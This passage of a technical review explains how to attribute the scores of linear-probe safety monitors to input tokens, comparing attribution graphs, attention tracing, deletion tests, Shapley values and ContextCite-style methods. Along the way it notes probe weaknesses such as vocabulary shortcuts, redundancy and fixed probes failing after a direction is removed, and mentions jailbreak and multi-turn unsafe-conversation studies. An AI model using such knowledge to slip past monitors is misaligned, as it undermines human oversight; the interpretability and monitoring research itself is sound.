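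The evidence that these methods find the right tokens comes almost entirely from tests on model outputs. Ferrando and colleagues and Arras and colleagues used logit differences between grammatical and ungrammatical words. Achtibat and colleagues tested image classes, film review sentiment, next words in Wikipedia and answers to questions, and Liu and colleagues tested the last word of stories and translations. Kissane and colleagues' sparse features and the neuron for cold are closer to a probe, and Popovič and Färber used trained probes to compare TokenScore with a gradient-based method. In all three cases, the evidence is mainly that the highlighted words make sense.

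It is hard to predict how well these results carry over from logits to probe scores. A probe in a middle layer has fewer layers below it, so fewer approximations accumulate, and a probe on the residual stream avoids the final normalisation. But Arras and colleagues found that AttnLRP did best on BERT and Llama while ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2, and they could not explain the difference. If the ranking changes between models that share most of their components, it could also change between a logit and a probe score in the same model.

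## Building a feature graph that ends at the probe

Recursive attribution has to stop at every MLP. One way around this is to replace the MLPs with substitutes made of sparse features. This gives a graph from the tokens through individual features to a chosen number, such as a probe score.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP using sparse features. Each feature *i* has an encoder vector $\mathbf{g}_i$, which detects a pattern in the MLP's input, and a decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The activation is the dot product of $\mathbf{g}_i$ with the input, plus a constant, if that sum exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. Above the threshold, the activation is therefore a linear function of the hidden state, like the output of a linear probe.

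Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a_i^{(k)}$ is the activation of feature *i* in layer *k*, the imitated output of the MLP in layer *l* is

$$\hat{\mathbf{m}}^{(l)} = \sum_{k\le l}\sum_i a_i^{(k)}\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\,k\to l}$$

Training a cross-layer transcoder minimises the difference between its outputs and the real MLP outputs, plus a penalty for active features. Letting features write to several layers shortens the paths through the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it could hide a real step-by-step process in the model.

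The imitation is far from perfect. Researchers at Anthropic trained a transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. On average, 88 features were active per token and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

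### Nodes and edges

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs back in at every layer and position, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors. The substitute then gives exactly the model's output for this prompt, and its only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold.

An attribution graph displays this calculation. Its nodes are the active features at each position, the token embeddings, the error terms that were added back, and the outputs. An edge from feature *n* to feature *m* has the value

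$$A_{n\to m} = a_n\,w_{n\to m}$$

where $w_{n\to m}$ is how much one unit of *n* adds to the input of *m* through attention and the residual stream. Effects that pass through a third feature appear as longer paths. Leaving out constants, the edges into a feature add up to its input, so each step back through the graph is an exact division.

With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can give millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and collect them in a matrix *A*. The strength of all paths between any two nodes is then

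$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Keeping only the nodes that most influence the output typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of what it explained.

A graph that reproduces the output can still be wrong about how the model produces it. The researchers checked this by suppressing features in the real model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the substitute model and the real one. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and diverged further after that, so short paths deserve more trust than long ones.

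### The probe score as the end point

The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues end at the logit of an output token, so they help little when the model recognises something without mentioning it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may continue with "removed", and a graph for that token doesn't directly show how the model recognised the toxicity.

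Concept-Targeted Attribution builds the graph from a probe score. The probe's weight vector **w** replaces a feature's encoder vector, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. The implementation uses *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), which accepts any direction in the hidden states as an end point. The library lists transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters, so building such a graph does not always require training a new transcoder.

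Palit and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with probes for four concepts:

- Toxicity, using pairs of a toxic sentence and a polite version of it.
- Sentiment, using positive and negative film reviews.
- Reasoning, using questions that take several steps and questions that only require recalling a fact.
- Truthfulness, using true and false statements about cities, translations and other facts.

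Each probe reads the last token. Its weight vector is the average hidden state of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, scaled to length 1. The score has no constant term, so a score of zero is not the boundary between the classes.

They chose the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply, provided that accuracy there is close to its peak. They did not rely on accuracy alone because residual connections can carry information that the model computed much earlier. They call the chosen layer the belief point and think the model is actively forming the concept there. For toxicity in Gemma, the belief point is layer 22, although toxicity is already linearly decodable in early layers. The steepest rise may therefore partly mark where the model amplifies a concept already present in earlier layers. Someone explaining a monitor's alarms would start the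 graph at the monitor's own layer, wherever the belief point is.

### How separate are probe features and output features?

For each of 50 prompts per concept, Palit and colleagues built one graph for the probe and one for the most likely next token. They then removed three groups of features in turn: those only in the probe graph, those only in the output graph, and those in both. The table gives the average probe score for Gemma-2-2B and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed.

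| Probe (layer) | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without output-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (22) | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment (21) | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning (15) | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness (14) | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

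For toxicity, removing about 190 probe-only features cuts the probe's score by 60% and changes no output tokens. Removing about 350 output-only features changes every output token but barely affects the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that concept detection and text generation use separate mechanisms.

That conclusion is too strong. The shared features affect the toxicity score even more than the probe-only ones, although there are fewer of them (about 166). Across all four concepts, shared features make up 46% to 60% of the probe graph. For truthfulness, removing them lowers the score by 93% and changes 67% of the output tokens, while removing the probe-only features lowers it by 29% and still changes a quarter of the tokens.

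The design also favours a clean result. A feature counts as output-only if it is in the output graph but was pruned from the probe graph, and pruning drops the features with the least influence on the probe. If the graphs are accurate, removing output-only features should hardly change the probe score. Features above the probe's layer can't affect the score at all, and Palit and colleagues do not say whether they excluded these. They also report no control that removes the same number of random features, so it is unclear how many output tokens would change after any removal of this size. The experiment still supports using the graphs to identify which features matter for which target.

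On Llama-3.2-1B, removing output-only features changed the next token for every prompt and removing probe-only features changed it for none, but the effects on the probe score are harder to interpret. For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features left the score at 0.11. There were only about 11 of them, and the probe, which reads layer 1, has an accuracy of 55.2%, barely above chance. There was therefore little to remove, and the result is not evidence for or against separation. For sentiment, removing the probe-only features raised the score from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a rise toward zero, but the new score is five times as far from zero as the old one. Removing the shared features raised the toxicity score from 0.43 to 0.67, when one would expect it to fall.

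### Predicting a probe's accuracy from the graph

Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of the graphs predicts a probe's accuracy. They described each graph with 35 numbers, such as its density and the strength of its strongest edge, and averaged these over 100 prompts for each concept and layer. They then used a regression model to predict the probe's validation accuracy at that layer from the averages. For Gemma, predicted and actual accuracy had a rank correlation ρ of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that predicts each layer's average accuracy across concepts. For toxicity, layers with more accurate probes had influence concentrated in fewer nodes, and their strongest edges were stronger.

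The 0.91 comes from about a hundred combinations of concept and layer, many of them near-duplicates. From the middle layers on, the graphs for neighbouring layers share about 90% of their features. The cross-validation kept each combination together but could put layer 14 of a concept in the training data and layer 15 in the test data. The model may therefore have estimated accuracy partly from neighbouring layers. The baseline also improves to 0.59 when one subtracts each concept's average accuracy, so depth explains more than the first comparison suggests.

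A stricter test leaves out a whole concept. For sentiment and reasoning in Gemma, the correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95, which is good evidence that the graph's shape contains some real information. But on Llama, it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. Palit and colleagues suggest using the shape as a "probe-free indicator" of how well a model has internalised a concept, but each graph starts from a trained probe. Anyone who has that probe and its labelled examples can measure its accuracy directly with a tiny fraction of the computation.

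### From the graph back to the tokens

An attribution graph contains a node for every token embedding, so one can divide the probe score among the source tokens. The influence matrix *B* is unsuitable for this because it uses absolute values and loses the sign. One can instead start with the score *s* at the probe and pass it back in proportion to the signed edges:

$$R_n = \sum_m \frac{A_{n\to m}}{a_m}\,R_m$$

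Here $R_n$ is the part of the score that passes through node *n*, and the sum covers all nodes *m* that *n* feeds into. For the probe, both *R* and *a* equal *s*. Relevance propagation uses this formula for linear layers.

In a simplified graph with invented numbers for the sentence "John hates parties, so he feels", the probe's score at "feels" is 2.0. A "bad mood" feature at the comma has an activation of 2.2, of which 1.6 comes from a "dislike" feature at "hates", 0.2 from the embedding of "parties" and 0.4 from an error node.

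| Node with an edge to the probe | Edge | "hates" | "parties" | "feels" | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad mood" feature at the comma | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 |
| "Dislike" feature at "hates" | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | – | – |
| Embedding of "feels" | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 | – |
| Error nodes | 0.3 | – | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The comma had the largest direct contribution in this sentence, but here it gets no credit because its own embedding contributes nothing. The graph also shows that "hates" acted mainly through a feature at the comma. The 0.5 from the error nodes can't be assigned to any token. Error nodes depend on earlier tokens, but the graph has no edges into them, so the trace ends there.

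With real transcoders, a large share of the influence can start at error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the embeddings. For one prompt they present as representative, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders of the same total size. Even in the better graph, 39% of the influence starts at error nodes. This share might be smaller for a probe in a middle layer, which has fewer layers below it.

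Errors can be largest on the inputs where explaining a monitor's output matters most. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal features to their source. This may be because transcoders are trained on ordinary text, while jailbreaks are often deliberately unusual.

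The graph also leaves out inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known names suppress a group of "can't answer" features. If a refusal probe gives a low score because the prompt contains a famous name, the graph will not show the suppressed features that explain the score. To find them, one has to compare the graph with one for a similar prompt that contains an unknown name.

This method takes far more computation than a gradient does. Building the graph requires a backward pass for each active feature, which means thousands of passes for a prompt of 60 tokens, the maximum length Palit and colleagues allowed. The transcoder must also be trained, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate takes about 210 hours on an H100 processor for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version with a larger transcoder.

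### Adding the attention patterns

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads attended where they did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model chose that word over any other.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by dividing the attention scores among pairs of features, as Kissane and colleagues had done for one path in GPT-2 small. Before the softmax, the score is a product of two hidden states. If each state is a sum of feature vectors $\mathbf{v}$, one can multiply it out:

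$$q_t\cdot k_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m(t)\,a_n(j)\;\mathbf{v}_m^{\top}W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_n + \text{terms with constants and errors}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which features at the reading position matched which features at the source. In the Sally example, the important heads attended to names, particularly those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the attention calculation alone, the model predicted generic names instead.

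Another of their examples suggests that tracing a truthfulness probe's output can go wrong without this step. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph traces the decisive features back to fairly generic noun features at "banana". However, different heads carry the information, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it does not. The colour word acts through the attention weights, so a graph with frozen attention could give "banana" most of the credit for a truthfulness score that depends on "yellow" or "red".

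With this extension, the steps through MLPs are no longer linear, because Kamath and colleagues replace transcoders with sparse features of the residual stream in every layer so that they can assign each edge to particular heads. Error nodes also remain a problem. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, they found that the model attends to the option with a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't see how other tokens had produced that feature because of the errors. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model features, has since made the tools easier to use by offering graphs with attention features and traced attention scores.

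### What the features reveal about a probe

Palit and colleagues report features, describing each by the texts that activate it, rather than dividing the probe score among tokens. A first-layer feature is almost as informative as a token score because it depends mostly on the word where it is active. Later features require further tracing. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes how to measure what each earlier token contributes to a transcoder feature through a particular attention head. This is the same split as for a probe, with the feature's encoder vector in place of **w**.

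To find features that matter across prompts, Palit and colleagues used the presence or absence of 100 features to predict how far the probe score lies from the class boundary. The predictions were good for toxicity, with a correlation of up to 0.86. Two first-layer features had the most influence, one active on insults about mental capacity and the other on swear words and slurs. Each occurred in about half of the prompts and shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points.

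The paired sentences were meant to prevent this kind of shortcut. Palit and colleagues argue that, because both versions have the same topic, the probe has to detect the intent to harm. But the polite versions also lack the rude words, so a probe can tell the versions apart by vocabulary. A probe that does this would probably flag friendly swearing and might miss a politely worded threat.

The sentiment probe has a different problem. Its most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect that a text is a film review. Another feature responds to superlatives, even inside proper names. Together, the features explained at most 23% of the variation in the score at any layer and 8% at the layer Palit and colleagues chose. Because the list leaves out most of what determines the probe's score, it can't show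 that the probe detects subject matter instead of sentiment.

The feature descriptions are also uncertain. The film-review feature also stands for swear words and slurs in the toxicity analysis. Palit and colleagues describe another feature as detecting newswire-style factual claims in one place and city names in another. A reviewer should read the texts that activate a feature before relying on its label.

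A direct test is to remove the suspicious features and see how the probe's output changes. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) did this with a classifier meant to predict professions from short biographies but trained on data that did not separate profession from gender. A person looked through the features in the classifier's graph and removed those irrelevant to profession. This worked as well as removing the 55 features that most affected gender predictions on balanced data, although the person had no such data. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned the procedure into a benchmark that ranks features by their attribution to the biased probe before removing the irrelevant ones. For the toxicity probe, one could remove the two first-layer features and measure how well the probe still recognises threats that contain no swear words.

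## Removing tokens to measure and check their effect

Deleting the word "emergency" and rerunning the probe was enough to explain the false alarm about the food delivery. This kind of experiment measures a token's total effect without assumptions about attention weights or MLPs, because the model recalculates everything from the changed text. It can also test attributions from other methods.

### Measuring a total effect

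The total effect of source token *j* on the probe score is

$$E(j) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus j})$$

where *x* is the original text and $x_{\setminus j}$ is the text without the token. A positive value means that the token supported the score. One runs the model on the original text as far as the probe's layer and records the score, then removes the token, runs the model again and reads the probe at the same token as before. After a deletion, that token has moved to the left, so its position number changes.

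If the reading position is in the model's reply, the reply has to stay fixed when a token is removed. Otherwise the model might write something else, and the scores before and after the removal would describe different texts. Running the model on a fixed text is called teacher forcing. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) uses it to find the prompt words that most influence a response. It removes one word at a time and measures the change in the existing response's average log probability per token. It ignores the sign of the change, since a change in either direction shows that the response depends on the word. An analysis of a probe should keep the sign, because it distinguishes the words that caused an alarm from those that nearly prevented it.

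Deleting tokens and having the model write its reply again tests whether those tokens affected the conversation, but does not measure how much they contributed to a score on the original text. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) studied conversations in which a user leads a chatbot to an unsafe answer over several turns. They deleted 15% of the user's words, chosen by an attribution model they had trained, and had the chatbot write its later replies again. Of the final replies that were unsafe without the deletion, 84.3% became safe. Deleting the same number of random words made 49.5% of the replies safe, so a large part of the effect did not depend on which words were deleted.

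### What to put in the token's place

Different ways of removing a token can give different results. The table shows four ways to remove "hates" from "John hates parties, so he feels".

| Method | What the model reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "John parties, so he feels" | The sentence can break or change its meaning |
| Neutral replacement | "John mentions parties, so he feels" | The neutral word has an effect of its own |
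| Matched counterfactual | "John loves parties, so he feels" | The result depends on both words |
| Blocked attention | The original text, but later positions can't attend to "hates" | The model had no such gaps in its training |

Deletion is the simplest method, but in this sentence it turns "parties" into a verb. The sentence now means that John goes to parties, so the experiment adds a new statement as well as removing the old one. Deletion also shifts all later tokens, which changes the distances that attention uses.

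Replacing a token keeps the sentence intact, but the measured effect is relative to the new word. Replacing "hates" with "loves" lowered the score by 3.5, from 2.0 to −1.5, while a neutral verb might lower it by only 1.9. Both numbers are correct, because the first compares dislike with liking and the second compares it with no stated opinion. For explaining an alarm, the neutral verb is usually closer to what a reviewer wants to know. The matched verb, "loves", is better for testing whether the probe responds to the meaning at all, because the two texts are otherwise identical.

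Blocking attention to a token leaves the text and the positions unchanged. To measure the token's total effect, we have to block attention to it in every layer and from every later position. If we block attention to "hates" only from the reading position, the comma still passes on the information, and the experiment measures little more than the direct path.

Removing a token can also change the score for reasons unrelated to the token's meaning. A probe learns its weight vector from ordinary sentences, so its training doesn't determine how it scores a broken one. Suppose deleting "hates" lowers a score by 1.0. If deleting unrelated verbs from similar sentences lowers it by 0.8 on average, most of the drop probably comes from damage to the sentence. One should therefore measure the effect of irrelevant removals of the same length and, where possible, average over several replacements for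 the token.

Subramanian and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how they removed words. Deleting the 15% of user words with the highest attributions changed 48.4% of a classifier's decisions from unsafe to safe, and replacing each letter of those words with a space changed 50.0%. This check is weak because both edits leave similar gaps in the sentence. Deleting the same number of random words is a better check. It changed only 11.2% of the decisions, so damage to the text explains only part of the effect.

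### When several tokens carry the same information

Removing one token at a time doesn't reveal its effect if another token is enough to keep the score the same. Suppose a probe's score is 2 if a message contains "bomb", "explosive" or both, and 0 otherwise. In a message with both words, removing either one leaves the score at 2, so each has a total effect of zero, but removing both lowers the score by 2.

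Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the 2 between the words. Imagine adding the words to the text one by one, in every possible order, and recording how much each word raises the score when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average rise over all orders. If "bomb" comes first, it gets 2 and "explosive" gets 0. If "explosive" comes first, it is the other way around, so each word gets an average of 1. For *n* source tokens, the formula is

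$$\phi_j = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(s(S\cup\{j\})-s(S)\big)$$

Here *N* is the set of all source tokens, *S* is any subset of *N* that excludes *j*, and *s*(*S*) is the score when the text contains only the tokens in *S*. The Shapley values add up to the score of the full text minus the score with all source tokens removed, so they satisfy completeness.

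But a Shapley value hides how the words interact. If the score were 2 only when both words were present, each word would again get 1:

| | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both words | 2 | 2 |
| Score with one word | 2 | 0 |
| Score with neither word | 0 | 0 |
| Drop after removing one word | 0 | 2 |
| Drop after removing both words | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each word | 1 | 1 |

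Without the word "bomb", the message would have passed in one column but not in the other, and the Shapley values don't distinguish the two cases. The drops for single and joint removals are therefore worth reporting next to the Shapley values.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a run for every subset of tokens, or about a million runs for 20 tokens. In practice, researchers average over a random sample of orders or subsets. *TokenShapley* (2025) tested Shapley values for tokens on 1,000 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. When each method could select five candidates, TokenShapley identified the correct sources with an F1 of 0.417. ContextCite, a method based on random deletions, reached 0.412 with 256 deletions per question and 0.329 with 8. The difference between 0.417 and 0.412 is too small to favour Shapley values, and the test traced the model's answers rather than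 a probe's output.

One can also search for a group of tokens to remove together. In *JOPA*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Removing either "doctor" or "patient" hardly changes the story, because the model can infer each from the other. They say that removing one word at a time would therefore rank "his" as the most important word.

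Chang and colleagues search for the *k* tokens whose joint removal most lowers the probability of the original response. Trying every group is impractical, since 100 tokens contain about 75 million groups of five. The search starts with the *k* tokens that have the largest gradients, then repeatedly swaps a token in the group for one outside it and keeps the swap if the probability falls further. They use it to explain model output, but it would work the same way with a probe score in place of the probability. However, searching for the largest drop may favour groups whose removal ruins the text, so one should check the result by replacing the tokens instead of deleting them.

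Redundancy also exists inside a single hidden state. *Refit the Probe* (2026) deletes a probe's direction from the hidden states and trains a new probe on what remains. The new probe can still recover the information because other directions also carried it. Deleting one direction therefore shows how much the model depends on that linear format, not whether it needs the information. After such a deletion, a monitor's fixed probe would no longer detect the information, even if the source tokens still influenced the state as much as before.

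### Fitting a linear model to random removals

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed at MIT, removes many sources at once and works out their separate effects afterwards. It explains why a model wrote a particular statement based on a given context, such as a set of news articles. A source can be a document, a sentence or a word, and the researchers mostly use sentences. The method has four steps:

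1. Keep or delete each source at random, with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model on the shortened context and record the probability of the original statement.
3. Repeat this for a number of random subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from the list of sources that were present.

The weights of the linear model are the attributions. If $v_i$ is 1 when source *i* is present and 0 when it is not, the fitted model is

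$$\hat{g}(v) = \hat{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \hat{w}_i\,v_i$$

ContextCite fits a linear model to the statement's log odds rather than its probability, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1 and so a straight line fits it badly.

An ordinary regression over *d* sources needs more than *d* runs. ContextCite can use fewer because it fits the weights with LASSO, a regression that sets small weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, the context had 98 sentences about Antarctica and the answer depended mainly on two of them, so 32 runs were enough.

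Tests of ContextCite used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and measured how far the statement's log probability fell after the top-ranked sentences were deleted. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Average attention weights came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. In a test with prompt injections, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. All of these results are about the model's output.

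Using a probe score instead simplifies the method. The score has no upper or lower limit, so one can fit the linear model to *s* directly, and each run can stop at the probe's layer. But one has to protect the reading position from deletion. With mean pooling, deleting a source also deletes reading positions, so the average can change even if the remaining hidden states don't. Averaging over a fixed set of positions that are never deleted avoids this.

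In the example with "bomb" and "explosive", a linear fit also gives each word 1. The average score is 2 with "bomb" and 1 without it, because "explosive" is present in half of the cases without "bomb". With more repetitions, the weights shrink almost to zero. If any one of ten slurs is enough for a score of 2, a random half of the text nearly always contains at least one of them. Each slur then makes a difference only when the other nine are missing, which happens in one of 512 subsets, so its weight is 2/512, or about 0.004. LASSO would set this to zero. The Shapley value is 0.2, because it gives more weight to nearly empty texts. For long, repetitive conversations, it is therefore better to vary how much each run removes than to always delete half.

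### Learning to predict the effect of removals

ContextCite starts from scratch for every statement. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) avoid this with a method called AT2, which learns to predict the effect of removals from attention weights. Each attention head gets a coefficient, and the attribution of source *i* is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h}\theta_{l,h}\,A_{l,h}(i)$$

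where $A_{l,h}(i)$ is the attention that head *h* in layer *l* gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the statement. The coefficients $\theta_{l,h}$ are the same for every text. In a question about a football player's field goals, for example, the head with the highest coefficient attended to the distances the model then mentioned, while a head with a coefficient near zero attended to unrelated words.

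To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 training texts, made 32 random removals in each and adjusted the coefficients until the predicted effects correlated with the measured ones. This took about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes per statement, so it would use the same amount of compute after about 2,000 statements.

Attributing a new statement then takes little compute. On Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even when it had to recalculate the attention weights from saved hidden states. It was about as accurate as ContextCite with many removals, and consistently more accurate than average attention or gradients. The tests used three models and 400 examples from each dataset, and included attributions to the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B writes before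 it answers. Training AT2 on general instructions worked about as well as training it on the task in question.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a more elaborate predictor, a language model trained to predict whether removing part of a prompt, such as a hint at the answer, would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. Both methods explain model output, and no test of either on a probe score has been reported.

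AT2 would need new training for each probe, because the heads that matter for the next word may not matter for toxicity. Heads above the probe's layer would need coefficients of zero. The attention weights at the reading position also show only the last step of the path, so in the sentence about John they would point to the comma instead of "hates".

A bigger problem is that a head can't raise the attribution of one token and lower that of another, because attention weights are never negative and each head has only one coefficient. This matters less for a statement the model has already written, since most of the important sources make it more likely. In a probe score, however, "crosses" and "river" can act in opposite directions through the same head. Replacing the attention weights with direct contributions, which can be negative, seems a natural way to adapt the method, but it is untested.

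If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads attend to evidence for both words, but it writes only one of them. This weakness of AT2 would disappear with a probe, because a probe's score depends on the hidden state and not on the word the software picks.

### Deletion curves and their controls

To test any attribution of a probe score, one can remove the highest-ranked tokens step by step and plot the score after each step. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly. The average drop over the first *K* steps sums up the curve:

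$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s(x)-s(x_{\setminus \text{top }k})\big)$$

Liu and colleagues used a measure of this kind to compare Jacobian Scopes with other gradient methods, but they measured the effect on an output word. For a probe, the curve has to show the probe score, because a correct attribution could look wrong on a curve for the output.

A drop means little without something to compare it with. The numbers in this table are invented:

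| Score after removing | 0 tokens | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution first | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.87 |
| Random tokens | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.27 |
| Highest attribution first, read by a probe with shuffled labels | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The second row shows how far the score falls when a text loses three random tokens. These should resemble the chosen tokens, because deleting a noun does more damage than deleting a comma. For a particularly close match, Subramanian and colleagues deleted passages of the same lengths from the same turns that their attribution model had selected, but at random places within those turns. This still changed 44.0% of the decisions, compared with 48.4% for the original selection. Their attribution model is therefore good at finding the right turn, but its choice of words within the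 turn adds little.

The third row compares the real probe with a second probe trained on the same hidden states but with shuffled labels, with both scores on a common scale. The second probe has learned nothing about the property, so removing the evidence for the property shouldn't affect its score much. If its score falls as far as the real probe's, the removal has probably disturbed the hidden state as a whole. One can also run the attribution method on the shuffled probe. If both heat maps highlight the start marker and the punctuation, they reflect the model's general attention patterns rather than what the real probe responds to. It is better to repeat the test with several shuffles, because a single shuffled probe can resemble the real one by chance.

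Deletion curves test only the top of the ranking. ContextCite and AT2 were also tested with the linear datamodeling score, which covers the rest. To compute it, one removes random subsets of tokens, adds up the attributions of the tokens that remain, and calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the measured results. This also shows whether tokens with negative attributions lower the measured result.

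Both tests favor some methods over others. *ContextCite* points out that removing one source at a time is by definition the best way to find the single source whose removal causes the largest drop. AT2 is trained on the same kind of removals later used to test it. Comparing such methods with gradients is fairer if the test uses a different kind of removal, such as replacing tokens if the method was trained with blocked attention. Redundant tokens also distort the curve. In the example with "bomb" and "explosive", the score stays at 2 until both words are removed, so a ranking that puts "bomb" first and "explosive" tenth looks useless for the first nine steps.

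### Planted and labelled evidence

Another test is to insert the evidence into the text. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid the message "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in long, unrelated essays and ended the prompt by asking for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they attributed its output word "Yin", rather than a probe's output, to the prompt. They measured how much of the attribution fell on the instructions, the message and the question, and treated the rest as error.

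Six popular methods, including gradient × input and AT2, were tested mainly on Llama-2-7B. They put more than half of the attribution in the wrong place even in the shortest prompts, and over 90% at 10,000 tokens. The errors were concentrated on common words such as "the" and "of", and at the ends of sentences and paragraphs.

This result is a serious reason for caution about heat maps of long texts, but the methods may still have identified relevant tokens. If the relevant parts made up 100 of the 10,000 tokens, spreading the attribution evenly would put 99% of it on irrelevant tokens. A method that puts 90% there can still rank the secret message first, because tiny errors on thousands of tokens add up. This may explain why AT2 did well in its developers' tests, which measured rankings and correlations, but badly in this one. The test also assumes that the essays have no influence. That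 is plausible for the choice of the word "Yin", but less so for its exact probability, because the essays take some of the model's attention away from the message.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different method that adds a bias to the attention each token receives and searches for the biases that make the output word most likely. They got the idea from prompts with contradictory passwords, where the model preferred the first one. Increasing the attention to the second password raised its probability from about 14 to 40%. In their tests, the method did 10 to 30% better than the others. It measures the effect of increasing attention to a token, not the effect of removing it.

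To test a probe's attribution, one could insert a threat into a long harmless document. The rise in the probe's score is the joint effect of the inserted words, so a good attribution should assign them about that amount in total. If the score doesn't rise, the probe has failed to detect the threat, and the document can't be used to test the attribution.

Subramanian and colleagues built a larger test, a collection of 4,167 conversations with labelled evidence. To label the evidence, they replaced a passage with a neutral phrase such as "the general topic being discussed" and had the chatbot write its replies again. If a safety judge's score for unsafe behaviour fell by at least 0.40, the passage counted as strong evidence. They used these labels to train their attribution model, MTAG-Probe. Despite its name, the model is a separate classifier with 397 million parameters that reads the text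 of the conversation, not a probe on the chatbot's hidden states.

The trained model identified which characters belonged to the evidence with an AUROC of 94.4, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Integrated gradients reached 53.3 and gradient × input 51.7. The gradient methods had a different target, the probability that the chatbot would write its first unsafe reply word for word. Neither the trained model nor the gradient methods used a hidden-state probe.

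The comparison is also uneven because the trained model learned from the same kind of labels that the test uses, while the gradient methods had no training. The labels indicate whether a rewritten conversation would become safer, which gradients don't measure. Integrated gradients also started from all-zero embeddings, a problematic baseline. The gradient methods could hardly pick out the right words, but they found the right turn fairly often. The gap was much smaller for ranking whole turns, with an average precision of 91.5 for the trained model, 83.1 for gradient × input and 76.0 for integrated gradients.

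A trained attribution model can also mark evidence where there is none. It marked at least one turn as evidence in 42.2% of 587 harmless conversations that resembled unsafe ones. An attribution calculated from a probe score at least describes a score the probe actually produced, whereas a trained model can misclassify the turns themselves.

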